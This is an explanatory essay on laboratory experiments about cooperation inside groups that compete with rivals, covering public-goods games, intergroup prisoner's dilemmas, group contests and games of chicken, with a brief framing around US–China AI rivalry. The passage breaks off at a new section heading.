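# Competition between groups and cooperation within them: the experiments, and what they suggest about national AI rivalry

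## The problem of cooperation inside competing groups

Armies, firms, political parties and sports teams compete with rivals, and each depends on what its members contribute. Members who work hard or take risks for the group bear the effort and risk themselves, while everyone in the group shares the benefit, including those who held back. Economists, psychologists and evolutionary biologists study this problem mostly through experiments in which small groups of volunteers play games for real money. They want to know whether having a rival makes people contribute more to their own group, and whether anyone ends up better off as a result.

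Goren and Bornstein (2000), in *The Effects of Intragroup Communication on Intergroup Cooperation*, point out that the benefits of winning, such as territory or a pay rise, are public goods, meaning that a group cannot deny them to members who did nothing to win them. They borrow an example from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a soldier in a large battle is safer taking no chances, whatever his comrades do. If every soldier reasons this way, the army collapses and they all fare worse than if they had fought.

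### The public-goods game

Experimenters study a simple form of the problem with the public-goods game. Each member of a group decides how much of an endowment to keep and how much to give to a pool. The members decide privately and at the same time. The experimenter then multiplies the pool and shares it equally among them, regardless of who gave what. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation* (Puurtinen and Mappes, 2008), students in Finland played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and the pool was doubled. *Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of the early experiments, introduces the subject with the same game, but with $5 in place of the 20 tokens.

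A token in the pool becomes two tokens, and each of the four players receives half a token. So the giver pays 1 and gets 0.5 back, while the group as a whole gets 2. If *g* is what a player gives and *G* is what all four give together, the player earns

20 − *g* + 0.5 × *G*

Since *G* includes *g*, each token a player gives changes that player's own earnings by −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, whatever the other three do.

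When all four give everything, the pool holds 80 tokens, grows to 160 and pays each player 40. When nobody gives, each player keeps 20, so full cooperation doubles everyone's income. But suppose one player keeps her 20 tokens while the other three give all of theirs. The pool holds 60, grows to 120 and pays each player 30. The three contributors finish with 30 and she finishes with 50. A lone contributor among three players who keep everything does worst of all, finishing with 10 tokens while the others finish with 30.

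Free-riding means taking a share of what others contribute while contributing little or nothing. A player who cares only about her own money does better by free-riding, whatever the others do. She gets 50 tokens instead of 40 if they contribute, and 20 instead of 10 if they don't. But four such players end up with 20 tokens each, when they could have had 40 by all contributing. The dilemma exists whenever the multiplier is larger than one and smaller than the number of players. With a multiplier of five in this group of four, each token contributed would return 1.25 to its giver, so even purely self-interested players would contribute everything.

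### What single groups do

Players are less selfish than this reasoning implies, at least at first. Some give nothing, some give everything, and Ledyard put the usual total at 40 to 60 percent of what would be best for the group. Later data support this range. *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2021) pooled 237 games with 17,940 participants and found that people gave an average of 49 percent of their endowment in the first round. Contributions then fell by 2.4 percentage points a round. In the example above, players would give about 10 tokens at first and roughly half a token less each round.

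*Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 1999) cites a survey of 12 experiments in which 73 percent of 1,042 people gave nothing in the final round. Contributions do not always fall steadily. In a 40-round experiment reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*, contributions in the plain version of the game fell, recovered about halfway through and then fell again.

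Researchers disagree about why contributions fall. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, called the decline a "lingering puzzle". On one account, most people are willing to give if others do, though perhaps slightly less than others. They start out expecting others to be generous, then meet free-riders, resent them and give less. Burton-Chellew and West defend the other account, that many people give at first because they misunderstand the game, then learn from their earnings that giving costs them money.

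The second account predicts that people will learn faster when their own choice has more influence on what they earn. In the four-player example, a player's own choice can move her earnings by 10 tokens and the other three players' choices can move them by 30, so she controls a quarter of the range of her possible earnings. Burton-Chellew and West had people put money into a "black box" without telling them that other players were involved. Contributions fell from 46 to 15 percent over 16 rounds when players controlled 43 percent of the range, but finished just above half when they controlled 11 or 12 percent. Across the 237 published games, contributions also fell faster when players had more influence over their own earnings.

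This is good evidence that learning drives part of the decline. But many people will pay to discipline a free-rider even when they have nothing to gain, so it does not show that people are indifferent to one another. Fehr and Gächter let members of four-person groups pay to reduce one another's earnings, which is called peer punishment. Each player had 20 tokens, and a token in the pool returned 0.4 to its giver. The experimenters reshuffled some groups every round, so players were very unlikely to meet again. In these groups, contributions averaged 3.7 tokens without punishment and 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, the final-round average was 3.2 tokens without punishment and 18.2 with it.

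Communication also raises cooperation. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 measured effects and found an increase of about one standard deviation, which is large by the standards of psychology. Face-to-face discussion raised cooperation much more than written messages did.

Punishment can raise contributions and still lower earnings, because both the punisher and the punished lose tokens, and these losses can exceed the gains from extra cooperation. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, ran 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants. In the first and broader wave of games, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody gives and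 1 is what it earns if everybody gives everything. Depending on the setting, punishment raised earnings by as much as 43 percent or cut them by as much as 44 percent. The best predictor of whether it helped or hurt earnings was whether players could communicate.

### A rival group and three standpoints

We can now add a second group of four and let the two compete. Bornstein (2002), in *Intergroup conflict*, classified games of this kind by the conflicts they create between what is rational for the individual, for the group and for all the players together. A choice is rational for the individual if it maximizes that member's own earnings, for the group if it maximizes the group's total earnings, and for all the players if it maximizes the combined earnings of both groups.

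The interests of a member, her group and the players as a whole can conflict. In the game that Goren and Bornstein used, a member always earns more by keeping her tokens, but each group does better if all its members contribute than if none do, whatever the rival group does. The players as a whole do best when nobody in either group contributes. A member who keeps her tokens is therefore both free-riding on her own group and sparing the other. An observer cannot tell from low total contributions alone whether the groups have failed to mobilise or have made peace.

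Keeping one's tokens is not always best from the collective standpoint, though. Whether it is depends on what the tokens do, as two extensions of the four-player example show.

In the first extension, designed by Puurtinen and Mappes, each group's pool still doubles. After members receive their shares, the experimenter compares the two groups' total earnings and moves twice the difference from the poorer group to the richer one. If all eight players give everything, the groups tie and everyone has 40 tokens. If nobody gives, they also tie, and everyone has 20. If one group gives everything and the other nothing, members of the first finish with 80 tokens each and members of the second with minus 20. The competition is harsh, but it only moves tokens between the groups, and contributions to either pool still double. Over ten rounds, players earned an average of 333 tokens with a rival group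 and 251 without one.

In the second extension there are no pools, and the two groups compete for a prize of 160 tokens, which the winners split equally, 40 to each member. A group's chance of winning equals its share of all the tokens that the two groups spend, or one half if neither spends anything. Spent tokens are lost whichever group wins. This is a group contest, and what members give to it is contest spending, which raises their group's chance of winning and produces nothing else. If nobody spends, each player keeps 20 tokens and has an even chance of winning 40 more, for an expected total of 40. If everybody spends everything, the chance is still even, but each player can expect only 20. These payoffs are the reverse of those in the public-goods game.

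Each group nevertheless has a reason to spend. Suppose the rivals put in 5 tokens each. If a group spends nothing, it is sure to lose, and its members keep 20 tokens each. If its members also put in 5 each, they can expect 35, and if they put in 10 each, they can expect nearly 37. But if the rivals then raise their spending to 10 as well, everyone can expect only 30. Each of these increases raises the expected earnings of the group that makes it but lowers the two groups' combined earnings.

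The difference is easiest to see in the effect of one extra token. The contest figures assume that each group has already spent 20 tokens in total.

| What one more token does | To its giver | To the giver's group, giver included | To the rival group | To everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game, no rival | −0.5 | +1 | – | +1 |
| Doubled pools, with transfers between rivals | 0 | +3 | −2 | +1 |
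| Contest for a fixed prize | about −0.5 | about +1 | about −2 | −1 |

For a member who considers only her own group, the games in the first and last rows are practically the same. In both, she gives up a net half token and her group gains one. Her willingness to make that sacrifice may be equally admirable in either game, but the sacrifice raises the total earnings of all the players in the public-goods game and lowers them in the contest.

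People don't reliably hold back when the spending is wasteful, either. Sheremeta (2015) reviewed the experiments in *Behavior in Group Contests* and reported that groups spend up to five times as much as they would in equilibrium, where no self-interested player can gain by changing only their own choice. Contributing more than selfishness predicts is the main source of loss in a contest, whereas it benefits the group in a public-goods game, where selfish players would give nothing.

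The middle row of the table is hard to interpret for a separate reason. Rivalry there makes people richer on average, but it also makes giving free. Contributing a token costs the giver half a token without a rival and nothing with one. If contributions rise in such a design, the cause may be loyalty to the group or simply the lower cost of giving. An experiment has to hold the member's own payoffs constant to separate these explanations.

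Outside the laboratory, the two kinds of contribution are usually mixed. A firm that outspends a competitor on research may win the market and also produce a useful invention, whereas most of what two armies spend against each other is gone when the fighting stops. Puurtinen and Mappes noted that real groups can both gain from their dealings, as in trade, or both lose, as in a war without a clear winner, and warned against assuming that competition between groups must raise productivity.

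The United States and China now compete over artificial intelligence, each with companies and partner countries on its side. Their rivalry could strengthen cooperation within each bloc, meaning the countries that coordinate on AI under American or Chinese leadership. Would that cooperation slow the race between the two blocs, leave it unchanged, or make it worse?

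## Team games and their predictions

Researchers often model a conflict between two groups as a game between two players. Goren and Bornstein give confrontations between superpowers and disputes between workers and managers as examples. Treating each group as a single player assumes that its members all want the same thing. It leaves out members who want their side to win but would rather someone else did the fighting. The public-goods game includes such members but has no rival group.

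*Team Games as Models of Intergroup Conflicts* (1993) argued that a model needs to include both the conflict between groups and the cooperation within them, because the conflict gives each group a reason to organise its members, and how well they do so determines who wins. The paper proposed using team games, in which two groups compete and each member decides individually what to contribute.

Palfrey and Rosenthal (1983) introduced the term "team game" in *A strategic calculus of voting*, while trying to explain why people bother to vote. They defined it as a game in which a player's payoff rises with what her own team does and falls with what the other team does. Each player also bears a cost that grows with how much she does herself, but apart from these costs, everyone on a team receives the same payoff.

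Team games differ in how Bornstein's three standpoints conflict. Goren and Bornstein used the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), in which contributing benefits a member's group but not the member herself or the players as a whole. In other games, a member's best choice depends on what her teammates do, or a group's best choice depends on what its rival does.

The predictions below assume that players care only about their own money, reason correctly and know what to expect from one another. Real players often depart from these predictions, which provide a baseline for measuring the direction and size of the departures.

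### The intergroup prisoner's dilemma

Suppose there are two groups of three. Each member has ten tokens, and every token she keeps is worth 2 points to her. A token she contributes pays 1 point to each member of her own group, herself included, and takes 1 point from each member of the other group. If she gives *x* tokens, her group gives *X* in total and the rivals give *Y*, she earns

2 × (10 − *x*) + *X* − *Y*

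Since *X* includes *x*, each token she gives changes her earnings by −2 + 1 = −1. This is true whatever the other five players do, so she always earns the most by keeping all her tokens. Game theorists call such a choice dominant. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for all six players to keep all their tokens and earn 20 points each.

But contributing the token gains her group 1 point overall, again whatever the rivals do, because one member loses 2 points and three members gain 1 each. A group that could bind its members would therefore have them contribute all their tokens. The table shows what each member earns if both groups act as units, with the row group's earnings first.

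| | Rivals keep everything | Rivals give everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Own group keeps everything** | 20, 20 | −10, 30 |
| **Own group gives everything** | 30, −10 | 0, 0 |

This is the ordinary two-person prisoner's dilemma. Each group earns more by giving, whatever the other group does, but if both give, everyone ends up with 0 points instead of 20. The benefits and the damage cancel out, and the 120 points that the tokens were worth are lost.

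The two-person model and the team model predict opposite outcomes from the same payoffs. Two groups that each act as one player would fight to a draw and earn nothing, but six selfish individuals would stay at peace without any agreement because none of them would contribute to the fight. Takács (2002) observes in *Social networks and intergroup conflict* that groups often don't fight each other because their members free-ride in this way. Anything that stops free-riding on both sides, such as strong leadership or loyalty, also removes this protection against conflict.

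Whether peace is best for everyone depends on the payoffs. Takács describes a form of the IPD in which tied groups receive higher rewards when more people take part, and the players do better if everyone contributes than if nobody does. In the form that Goren and Bornstein used, the players do better if nobody contributes, which makes it the better model of an arms race.

The groups can also reach peace if the game is repeated. Suppose each group can bind its members and keeps its tokens as long as the other does, but gives everything in all later rounds if the other breaks the peace. Breaking the peace earns a group 30 points a member once and 0 from then on, while keeping it earns 20 in every round. If the chance of another round is always *p*, keeping the peace earns 20/(1 − *p*) points a member on average, which is at least 30 when *p* is at least one third.

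Permanent conflict is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and it is the safer choice. A group that always gives everything never earns less than 0 points per member, whereas one that holds back risks earning −10.

Goren and Bornstein expected these two routes to produce different patterns of contributions over time. If individuals gradually learn that contributing doesn't pay, contributions should fall unevenly, because people learn at different speeds. If groups make peace by responding to each other, contributions should stop abruptly and stay at zero. If groups try this and fail, contributions should rise to nearly the maximum.

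### Adding a harmless pool

A member who contributes in the IPD may want to help her own group, hurt the other one, or both. Her choice doesn't show which, because every token she contributes does both. To separate the two motives, the IPD-MD game (MD stands for "maximizing difference") adds a second pool, where a token still gives 1 point to each member of the giver's group but takes nothing from the other group. Members can also contribute to the original pool or keep their tokens.

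With the same groups of three and ten tokens worth 2 points each, the main outcomes are as follows.

| What the groups do | Each member of group A earns | Each member of group B earns |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps everything | 20 | 20 |
| Everyone gives everything to the harmless pool | 30 | 30 |
| Everyone gives everything to the harmful pool | 0 | 0 |
| A uses the harmful pool, B the harmless one | 30 | 0 |

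A selfish member still keeps everything, since she loses 1 point on balance for each token she puts in either pool. A member who cares only about her own group's earnings should give all her tokens, but she has no reason to prefer either pool, since a token adds 1 point to her group's total in both. Her choice of pool therefore depends on her attitude to the rivals. She uses the harmless pool if she would rather not hurt them, and the harmful one if she wants her group to be as far ahead as possible, because a token there widens the gap between the groups' totals by 4 points instead of 1.

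A player can't justify contributing to the harmful pool as self-defence, at least when the groups play only once. Nothing her group does reduces the damage the rival group can inflict, and weakening that group brings no later advantage. In a repeated game, she might use the pool to retaliate or to deter the other group.

The new pool also changes what is best for everyone, because the players now earn most when they all put their tokens in this harmless pool rather than keep them. Keeping one's tokens still spares the rivals, but one's own group could now earn more without harming them.

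### Spending in a group contest

In both of these games a token has the same effect however many others have been given, but in a group contest its effect depends on how much the two sides are already spending. *Inter-Group Conflict and Intra-Group Punishment in an Experimental Contest Game* (Abbink, Brandts and colleagues, 2007) sets out a simple version. Each member of the winning group gets the full value of the prize, *V*. As before, a group's chance of winning is its share of the total spending.

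Let *X* be what a member's group spends, *Y* what the rivals spend and *x* her own part of *X*. Leaving aside her endowment, she can expect to earn

*V* × *X*/(*X* + *Y*) − *x*

We can find the equilibrium by asking when she would stop spending. If *Y* stays the same and *X* rises slightly, her group's chance of winning rises at the rate *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)². One more token is therefore worth *V* × *Y*/(*X* + *Y*)² to her, and it costs her 1. She gains by spending more as long as the benefit is larger than the cost, and she stops when they are equal:

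*V* × *Y* = (*X* + *Y*)²

The same calculation for a member of the rival group gives

*V* × *X* = (*X* + *Y*)²

The right-hand sides are identical, so *X* and *Y* must be equal. Replacing *Y* with *X* in either equation gives *V* × *X* = 4*X*², and dividing by 4*X* gives

*X* = *V*/4

If the prize is worth 1,000 points to each member, each group spends 250, for a total of 500. Peace, where neither group spends anything, is not an equilibrium. Each group would have an even chance of winning, and any member could make her group certain to win by spending a single token.

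A group's predicted spending does not depend on its size, because each member weighs the cost of a token against her own 1,000 points and ignores what her teammates would gain. Once her group has spent 250, another token is not worth buying for her, no matter who spent the first 250. If a new member joins and contributes, the others cut back by the same amount. A lone player facing a group of four would also spend 250 and would have an even chance of winning.

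The theory predicts only the group's total spending. Four members could spend 62.5 points each, or one could spend all 250 while three spend nothing. Sheremeta notes that all but one member may free-ride in equilibrium. If the members value the prize differently, the theory also predicts who spends. A token worth exactly 1 point to the member who values the prize most is worth less than 1 to everyone else, so only she spends. *The Logic of Human Intergroup Conflict* (Rusch, 2023) describes this as a collective action problem that groups can try to overcome with punishment or rewards.

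Free-riding holds down spending on both sides here, as it does in the IPD. Suppose a group of four could make its members maximise their combined earnings. Winning is worth 4,000 points to the group as a whole, so if its rivals spend 250, it does best by spending 750. Compared with spending 250 itself, this raises its chance of winning from one half to three quarters and its expected total from 1,750 to 2,250 points. But if the rivals also maximise their combined earnings, both groups end up spending 1,000. Each then has an even chance of winning and an expected total of only 1,000 points.

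Selfish players do not escalate without limit, however. Solving the first equation for *X* shows how much a group of selfish members would spend in response to any *Y*:

*X* = √(*V* × *Y*) − *Y*

With *V* at 1,000, they would spend 160 points if the rivals spent 40, and 250, the most they would ever spend, if the rivals spent 250. They would spend only 160 if the rivals spent 640, and nothing if the rivals spent 1,000. Rusch lists this "discouragement effect" among the more robust features of conflict models. On these assumptions, a side that faces a much stronger effort should cut its spending. A race in which each side keeps raising its spending in response to the other's increases therefore needs another explanation, such as loyalty, a desire to win for its own sake or a prize that grows more valuable.

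The prediction of *V*/4 also depends on how strongly spending determines who wins. Sheremeta's general model raises each group's spending to a power *r* before calculating the shares. At *r* = 1, the contest is the lottery described above. When *r* is smaller, luck matters more, and the same steps give predicted spending of *rV*/4. When *r* is infinite, the group that spends more always wins.

The prediction also depends on how the winners share the prize. In the earlier example, the winners split 160 tokens equally among four members, so *V* is each member's 40 tokens and each group should spend 10. In a larger group, each member's share of the same prize would be smaller, so each would have less reason to contribute.

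### Step-level contests

In a step-level contest, members choose only whether to contribute, and the group with more contributors wins. Elections work this way, and Palfrey and Rosenthal analysed this game. Suppose each member of the winning group gets 100 points, each contributor gives up 20, and a coin toss decides a tie.

Unlike in the IPD, no choice is always best. A member who can't change the result should keep her 20 points. But if the groups are level without her, her contribution turns an even chance into a certain win, which is worth 50 points to her. If her group is one contribution behind, she can turn a certain loss into an even chance, which is also worth 50.

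When the two groups are the same size, this reasoning leads everyone to contribute. If three members face three others and all contribute, the groups tie and each player can expect 50 − 20 = 30 points. Anyone who drops out saves 20 points but makes her group lose, so nobody drops out. If nobody contributed, each player could expect 50 points, but any one of them could raise that to 80 by contributing. Palfrey and Rosenthal proved that full participation is the only equilibrium in fixed choices when the groups are equal and contributing costs less than half the prize. If it costs more than half, nobody contributes.

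A rival group can therefore end free-riding even among people who feel no loyalty to one another. Selfish players give everything in this game because each of them can decide the outcome, whereas they keep everything in the IPD.

When the groups are of unequal size, no set of fixed choices is stable. If one group leads by two or more contributors, no single contribution changes the result, so each contributor would rather withdraw. If the groups are tied, the larger one has a non-contributing member who could win the contest for it by contributing. If one group leads by a single contributor, the losing group either has a non-contributing member who could force a tie, or has everyone contributing, in which case each member would do better not to contribute. In equilibrium, at least some members must therefore choose at random whether to contribute.

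In large electorates, Palfrey and Rosenthal found only two types of equilibrium. In one, hardly anyone votes. In the other, turnout is about twice the minority's share of the electorate, so if 40 percent of voters belong to the smaller side, about 80 percent of all voters turn out. When the status quo wins ties, this high turnout can still be an equilibrium even if voting costs nearly 37 percent of what a voter gains from victory.

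The rule for ties can also favour one group. Bornstein, Kugler and Zamir (2005), in *One team must win, the other need only not lose*, analysed a contest between groups of three in which one group, chosen in advance, wins any tie. In one of the two solutions they derived, members of the favoured group are slightly more likely to contribute than their rivals; in the other, members of the disadvantaged group are much more likely to do so. Attacker-defender contests create a similar difference through the prize, because one side can gain and the other can only keep what it has.

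### Chicken and assurance

Some conflicts are so destructive that a group would rather yield than fight an opponent that refuses to. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir designed the intergroup game of chicken to represent such conflicts, including wars and strikes (*Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person, and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, 1997). If one group competes and the other yields, the competing group wins and all its members benefit. If neither yields, the result is disastrous for everyone.

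We can turn the earlier IPD table into a game of chicken by changing one outcome, so that each member loses 30 points instead of earning 0 when both groups compete. If its rival yields, a group still prefers to compete, because each member earns 30 points instead of 20. But if its rival competes, the group now prefers to yield, because each member loses 10 points instead of 30.

This game has two equilibria in fixed choices, and in each of them one group yields and the other wins. Each group wants to win, so it has a reason to convince the other that it will never back down. In another equilibrium, the groups randomise, and each competes with a probability of one third. Competing and yielding then both bring an average of 10 points a member, so neither group can gain by changing its odds. Both groups compete at the same time in one round out of nine, on average.

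The members face a similar standoff among themselves. Each may want her group to stand firm but hope that a teammate will make the sacrifice. Palfrey and Rosenthal illustrate this with two voters on the same side with no opponents. One vote is enough to win, so each would prefer the other to cast it, although either would vote if she knew the other would not. In Bornstein and colleagues' intergroup game, people play chicken within their team and against the other team at the same time.

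Bornstein and Gilula (2003) compared team games of chicken and assurance. In chicken, a group's only reason to compete is greed, because it can exploit a rival that yields but does worse by fighting one that competes than by yielding to it. In assurance, neither group gains by attacking a peaceful rival, so the only reason to compete is fear that the other side will attack. The prisoner's dilemma includes both reasons. The numbers below illustrate the difference, with each group acting as a unit.

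| What each member earns | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups yield | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Own group competes, rival yields | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Own group yields, rival competes | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both groups compete | 0 | −30 | 0 |
| Reason to compete | greed and fear | greed | fear |

The remedies also differ. In assurance, neither group gains by attacking if the other holds back, so a credible promise to hold back is enough to keep the peace. In chicken, a group that is sure its rival will hold back does better by attacking, so reassuring a rival can lead it to attack. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, a promise doesn't change what either group should do unless something enforces it.

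### The effect of one more contribution

The last table uses the numbers from the examples above. Groups have three members in every game except the group contest, where each group has four members and spends 250 points. For chicken, the table shows the effect of a contribution that switches a whole group from yielding to competing. The stakes differ between games, so only the signs can be compared across rows.

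| Game | The giver | Her group, including her | The rival group | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| IPD-MD, harmless pool | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| IPD-MD, harmful pool | −1 | +1 | −3 | −2 |
| Group contest | about 0 | about +3 | about −4 | −1 |
| Step-level contest, if she makes or breaks a tie | +30 | +130 | −150 | −20 |
| Step-level contest, if she changes nothing | −20 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
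| Chicken, if the rivals yield | depends on her share of the cost | +30 | −90 | −60 |
| Chicken, if the rivals compete | a loss | −60 | −180 | −240 |

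## The same dilemma with and without a rival group

To test whether a rival makes people more willing to give, experimenters can remove the other group from the IPD, which leaves an ordinary public-goods game, and see whether people give less. The comparison works because a contribution costs the giver the same amount in both games.

### Equal private costs

Bornstein and Ben-Yossef compared the same dilemma with and without a rival group in *Cooperation in Intergroup and Single-Group Social Dilemmas* (1994), using 90 male students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. According to *Experimentvorstellung*, Dengler and Mahl's presentation on the experiment, the students played in groups of three and could not communicate. Each had 5 shekels and had to keep or contribute the whole sum. A contribution paid 3 shekels to each member of the group, so the giver lost 2 and the group gained 4 in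 total. In the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), it also took 3 shekels from each of the three rivals. A third of the sessions used the IPD, a third used a single-group game with high payoffs and a third used one with low payoffs. Using both controls makes it less likely that the general level of earnings explains the result.

The students contributed 1.8 times as often in the IPD as in the low-payoff control, and 2.3 times as often as in the high-payoff one. They did so even though a contribution lowered all the players' combined earnings by 5 shekels in the IPD and raised them by 4 in the single-group games.

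Students with rivals also expected more contributions from their teammates and from the other group. Many people give more when they think others will, so a rival may increase contributions partly by making players more optimistic about their own group. But people also tend to assume that others think as they do, so students who had already decided to contribute may have expected more from others for that reason.

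The effect did not last when people played repeatedly. In *Experimental study of repeated team-games*, Bornstein, Winter and Goren (1996) ran both games for 40 rounds. Contributions started higher in the intergroup prisoner's dilemma (IPD), then fell until the two games no longer differed. Goren and Bornstein cite two other repeated IPD experiments in which contributions also declined steadily. In their own experiment, players who could not communicate contributed only 25 percent of the time over 60 rounds.

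Bornstein and colleagues attribute the decline to learning. They simulated players who become more likely to repeat a choice that has paid well, and the results supported this explanation. The simulated players had no group loyalty, so contributions can fade without any change in how people feel about their group. The simulations do not explain why real people gave more at the start when they had a rival. Perhaps they felt more loyal to their group then, or perhaps players trying to beat the other side needed some rounds to notice that they would have earned more by keeping their money.

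A later attempt to reproduce the original doubling mostly failed. In *Social Motives in Intergroup Conflict*, Weisel and Zultan put 444 people in Jena, Germany, into groups of three and had each person decide once. They multiplied the Jerusalem costs and benefits by ten. Contributing cost 50 units and paid 30 to each group member, so a contributor lost 20 by doing it. Even the instructions for the single-group game mentioned a second group, so that its mere presence could not explain a difference between the games.

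They also varied how the instructions described the payoffs. Some participants saw tables like those in the Jerusalem experiment. When there was a rival group, these tables showed how a player's earnings depended on the difference between the two groups' numbers of contributors. Other participants read how each contribution affected each individual. The payoffs were the same under both descriptions.

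With the tables, 38 percent contributed in the single-group game and 42 percent in the IPD, a difference that could easily be chance. With the individual descriptions, 42 percent contributed without a rival group and 22 percent with one, the opposite of the effect in Jerusalem.

Weisel and Zultan did find something like the original effect among participants who had shown, in a separate series of choices, that they would give up money to benefit a stranger. When these people saw the tables, they contributed more in the IPD than in the single-group game. Weisel and Zultan suggest that the Jerusalem sample may have included more such people, but nobody measured this at the time. They also cite an experiment by Probst, Carnevale and Triandis (1999) in which only people who agreed with statements such as "winning is everything" contributed more in the IPD. Generosity towards strangers and a love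 of winning seem unlikely to both be the trait that matters, so the two results may come from different motives or from chance.

Weisel and Zultan added a third, lopsided game that gives the best evidence for a motivational effect. One group's contributions harmed a second group, whose own contributions affected only its own members. For members of the second group, contributing cost the same and achieved the same as in the single-group game. The only difference was that the first group could reduce their earnings. With the tables, 60 percent of them contributed, against 38 percent in the single-group game. They could not hurt the first group, so neither spite nor retaliation can explain the increase. Members of the first group, who could do harm but were safe themselves, contributed 38 percent of the time, the same as people without rivals.

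So a threat to the group can raise cooperation even when private incentives stay fixed, but it did so only when the instructions presented the payoffs as a comparison between groups. When they described harm to individuals, just 26 percent of the exposed group contributed. Weisel and Zultan conclude that people defend a group they see as threatened but look after themselves when they feel personally threatened. They had not predicted the effect of personal threat, and with about 55 people in each condition, it needs replication.

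### Rivals that make contributing cheaper

The largest increases come from experiments in which a rival also changes the giver's own earnings. One is Puurtinen and Mappes's game, in which transfers between the groups make giving free. They had 192 students play ten rounds with a rival and ten without, and half of the students started with the rival. The students had new group-mates every round, so nobody could build up trust or take revenge.

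People gave about 13 of their 20 tokens a round with a rival, or 67 percent, and about 5 without one, or 25 percent. We calculated this from their average earnings, which were 333 tokens with a rival and 251 without. Transfers cancel out across all players, so the average player earns her 20 tokens a round plus however many she gives.

Contributions fell over the ten rounds when there was no rival and stayed nearly level when there was one. The learning account predicts this difference, because players who lose nothing by giving don't learn from their earnings to give less. But it doesn't predict that people would give two thirds of their tokens. Some goodwill towards teammates, or some wish to beat the rival group, must have played a part, though even a weak motive is enough when players lose nothing by giving.

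Puurtinen and Mappes also asked the students how they felt. With a rival, the students saw their group-mates more as collaborators and less as competitors. Their anger at group-mates who gave less than they did was 14 points higher on a 100-point scale, and their guilt at earning more than the others was 5 points higher. They could not punish anyone or make amends, so neither emotion had a practical use in the game. Puurtinen and Mappes took this as a sign that conflict between groups triggers emotions that support cooperation within them.

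Some of the anger may have a simpler explanation, which is that free-riders did twice as much harm to their group-mates when there was a rival group. Each token a free-rider kept cost every other member half a token without a rival and a whole token with one.

Burton-Chellew, Ross-Gillespie and West reported similar results in 2010, in an experiment where groups competed for money. Under competition, players gave more to their own groups and were more likely to think of group-mates as collaborators. Players who thought of them this way also gave more when there was no competition. A rival may therefore raise contributions by changing how people see their group, but it could also be that players see their group-mates as collaborators because those group-mates are generous.

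A study from Bogotá, *Between-group competition enhances cooperation in resource appropriation games* (Cárdenas, Gómez and Mantilla, 2018), tested whether competition can also encourage people to take less from a shared resource. Groups of four shared a stock of 20 units, and each member could take up to five. A unit paid 1 to the person who took it. If nobody took it, it paid 0.35 to each member, or 1.4 in total. Leaving a unit therefore cost a player 0.65 but benefited her group, like a contribution in a public-goods game.

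The 276 students played 20 rounds. In rounds 6 to 15, some sessions ranked the groups by their earnings, raised the earnings of the best group by 10 percent and cut those of the worst by 10 percent. Students in the control sessions also saw how their groups ranked, but the ranking did not affect their pay. In the first five rounds with the bonus, students took an average of 2.90 units when three groups competed and 2.81 when five did, compared with 3.74 in the control sessions. Put as contributions, they left 42 to 44 percent of what they could have taken, instead of 25 percent. (The 31 percent reduction in the paper's abstract expresses the gap as a share of the lower figure.)

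Cárdenas and colleagues made the bonus small enough that taking everything was still the selfish choice, but it lowered the cost of restraint. If a player earning 6 units a round lifted her group by one rank out of three, she gained about 0.6, which nearly made up for the 0.65 she had given up. She could rarely count on a single unit changing the ranking, so her average cost was probably closer to the original 0.65. The fall in taking looks too large for self-interest alone to explain, but some of it may come from the lower cost. *Between-group competition, intra-group cooperation and relative performance* (Cárdenas and Mantilla, 2015) reports an earlier public-goods experiment in which people also reacted more strongly to their group's rank when it affected their pay.

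People in the Bogotá experiment took less when their group ranked low against other groups, and more when they themselves ranked low against other individuals. After the bonus ended, students in the sessions that had used it still took about 0.3 units less than the control students, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Elimination is the most extreme version of competition between groups. In *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, Eckel, Fatas and colleagues studied it with 168 students in Valencia, who played in fixed groups of four. Each student received 50 units a round and lost half a unit, on net, for every unit they put in the pool. The experimenters announced that after ten rounds they would exclude the lowest-earning third of the groups. Members of those groups would collect only their 50 units a round for the remaining ten rounds,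 while the other groups played on.

Under this threat, the students gave 92 percent of their endowments, compared with 35 percent in the ordinary game. When the experimenters made individuals compete instead, by threatening to exclude the lowest-earning third from all groups, students gave 36 percent. We would expect this if players were self-interested, since a generous player earns less than the free-riders in her own group and is more likely to be excluded. When the experimenters told groups how they ranked but excluded no one, students gave 42 percent, which did not differ significantly from the ordinary game.

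*Local competition promotes hurtful behaviour* (2026) found that when people competed inside isolated groups, they often hurt one another out of spite or revenge. When the competition extended across several groups, they mostly hurt free-riders and rewarded those who had helped.

Eckel and colleagues argue that the threat left the theoretical prediction unchanged. They reason that selfish players would give nothing in the last ten rounds, so surviving would be worth no more than sitting out, and nobody would contribute in the first ten rounds to survive. But this assumes that players expected surviving groups to stop cooperating. The survivors gave an average of 62 percent, which earned each of them about 81 units a round instead of 50, so survival was worth about 310 units over ten rounds. Giving everything for the first ten rounds cost a player 250. Anyone who foresaw this and thought her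 own giving would decide whether the group survived had a selfish reason to contribute everything. Eckel and colleagues did not ask players what they expected, so they can't tell how many reasoned this way.

Once the threat had passed, the survivors' contributions dropped from 85 to 28 percent within ten rounds, despite their groups' long record of almost complete cooperation. By the last round, their contributions were not measurably higher than the other students'.

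### A target without a rival

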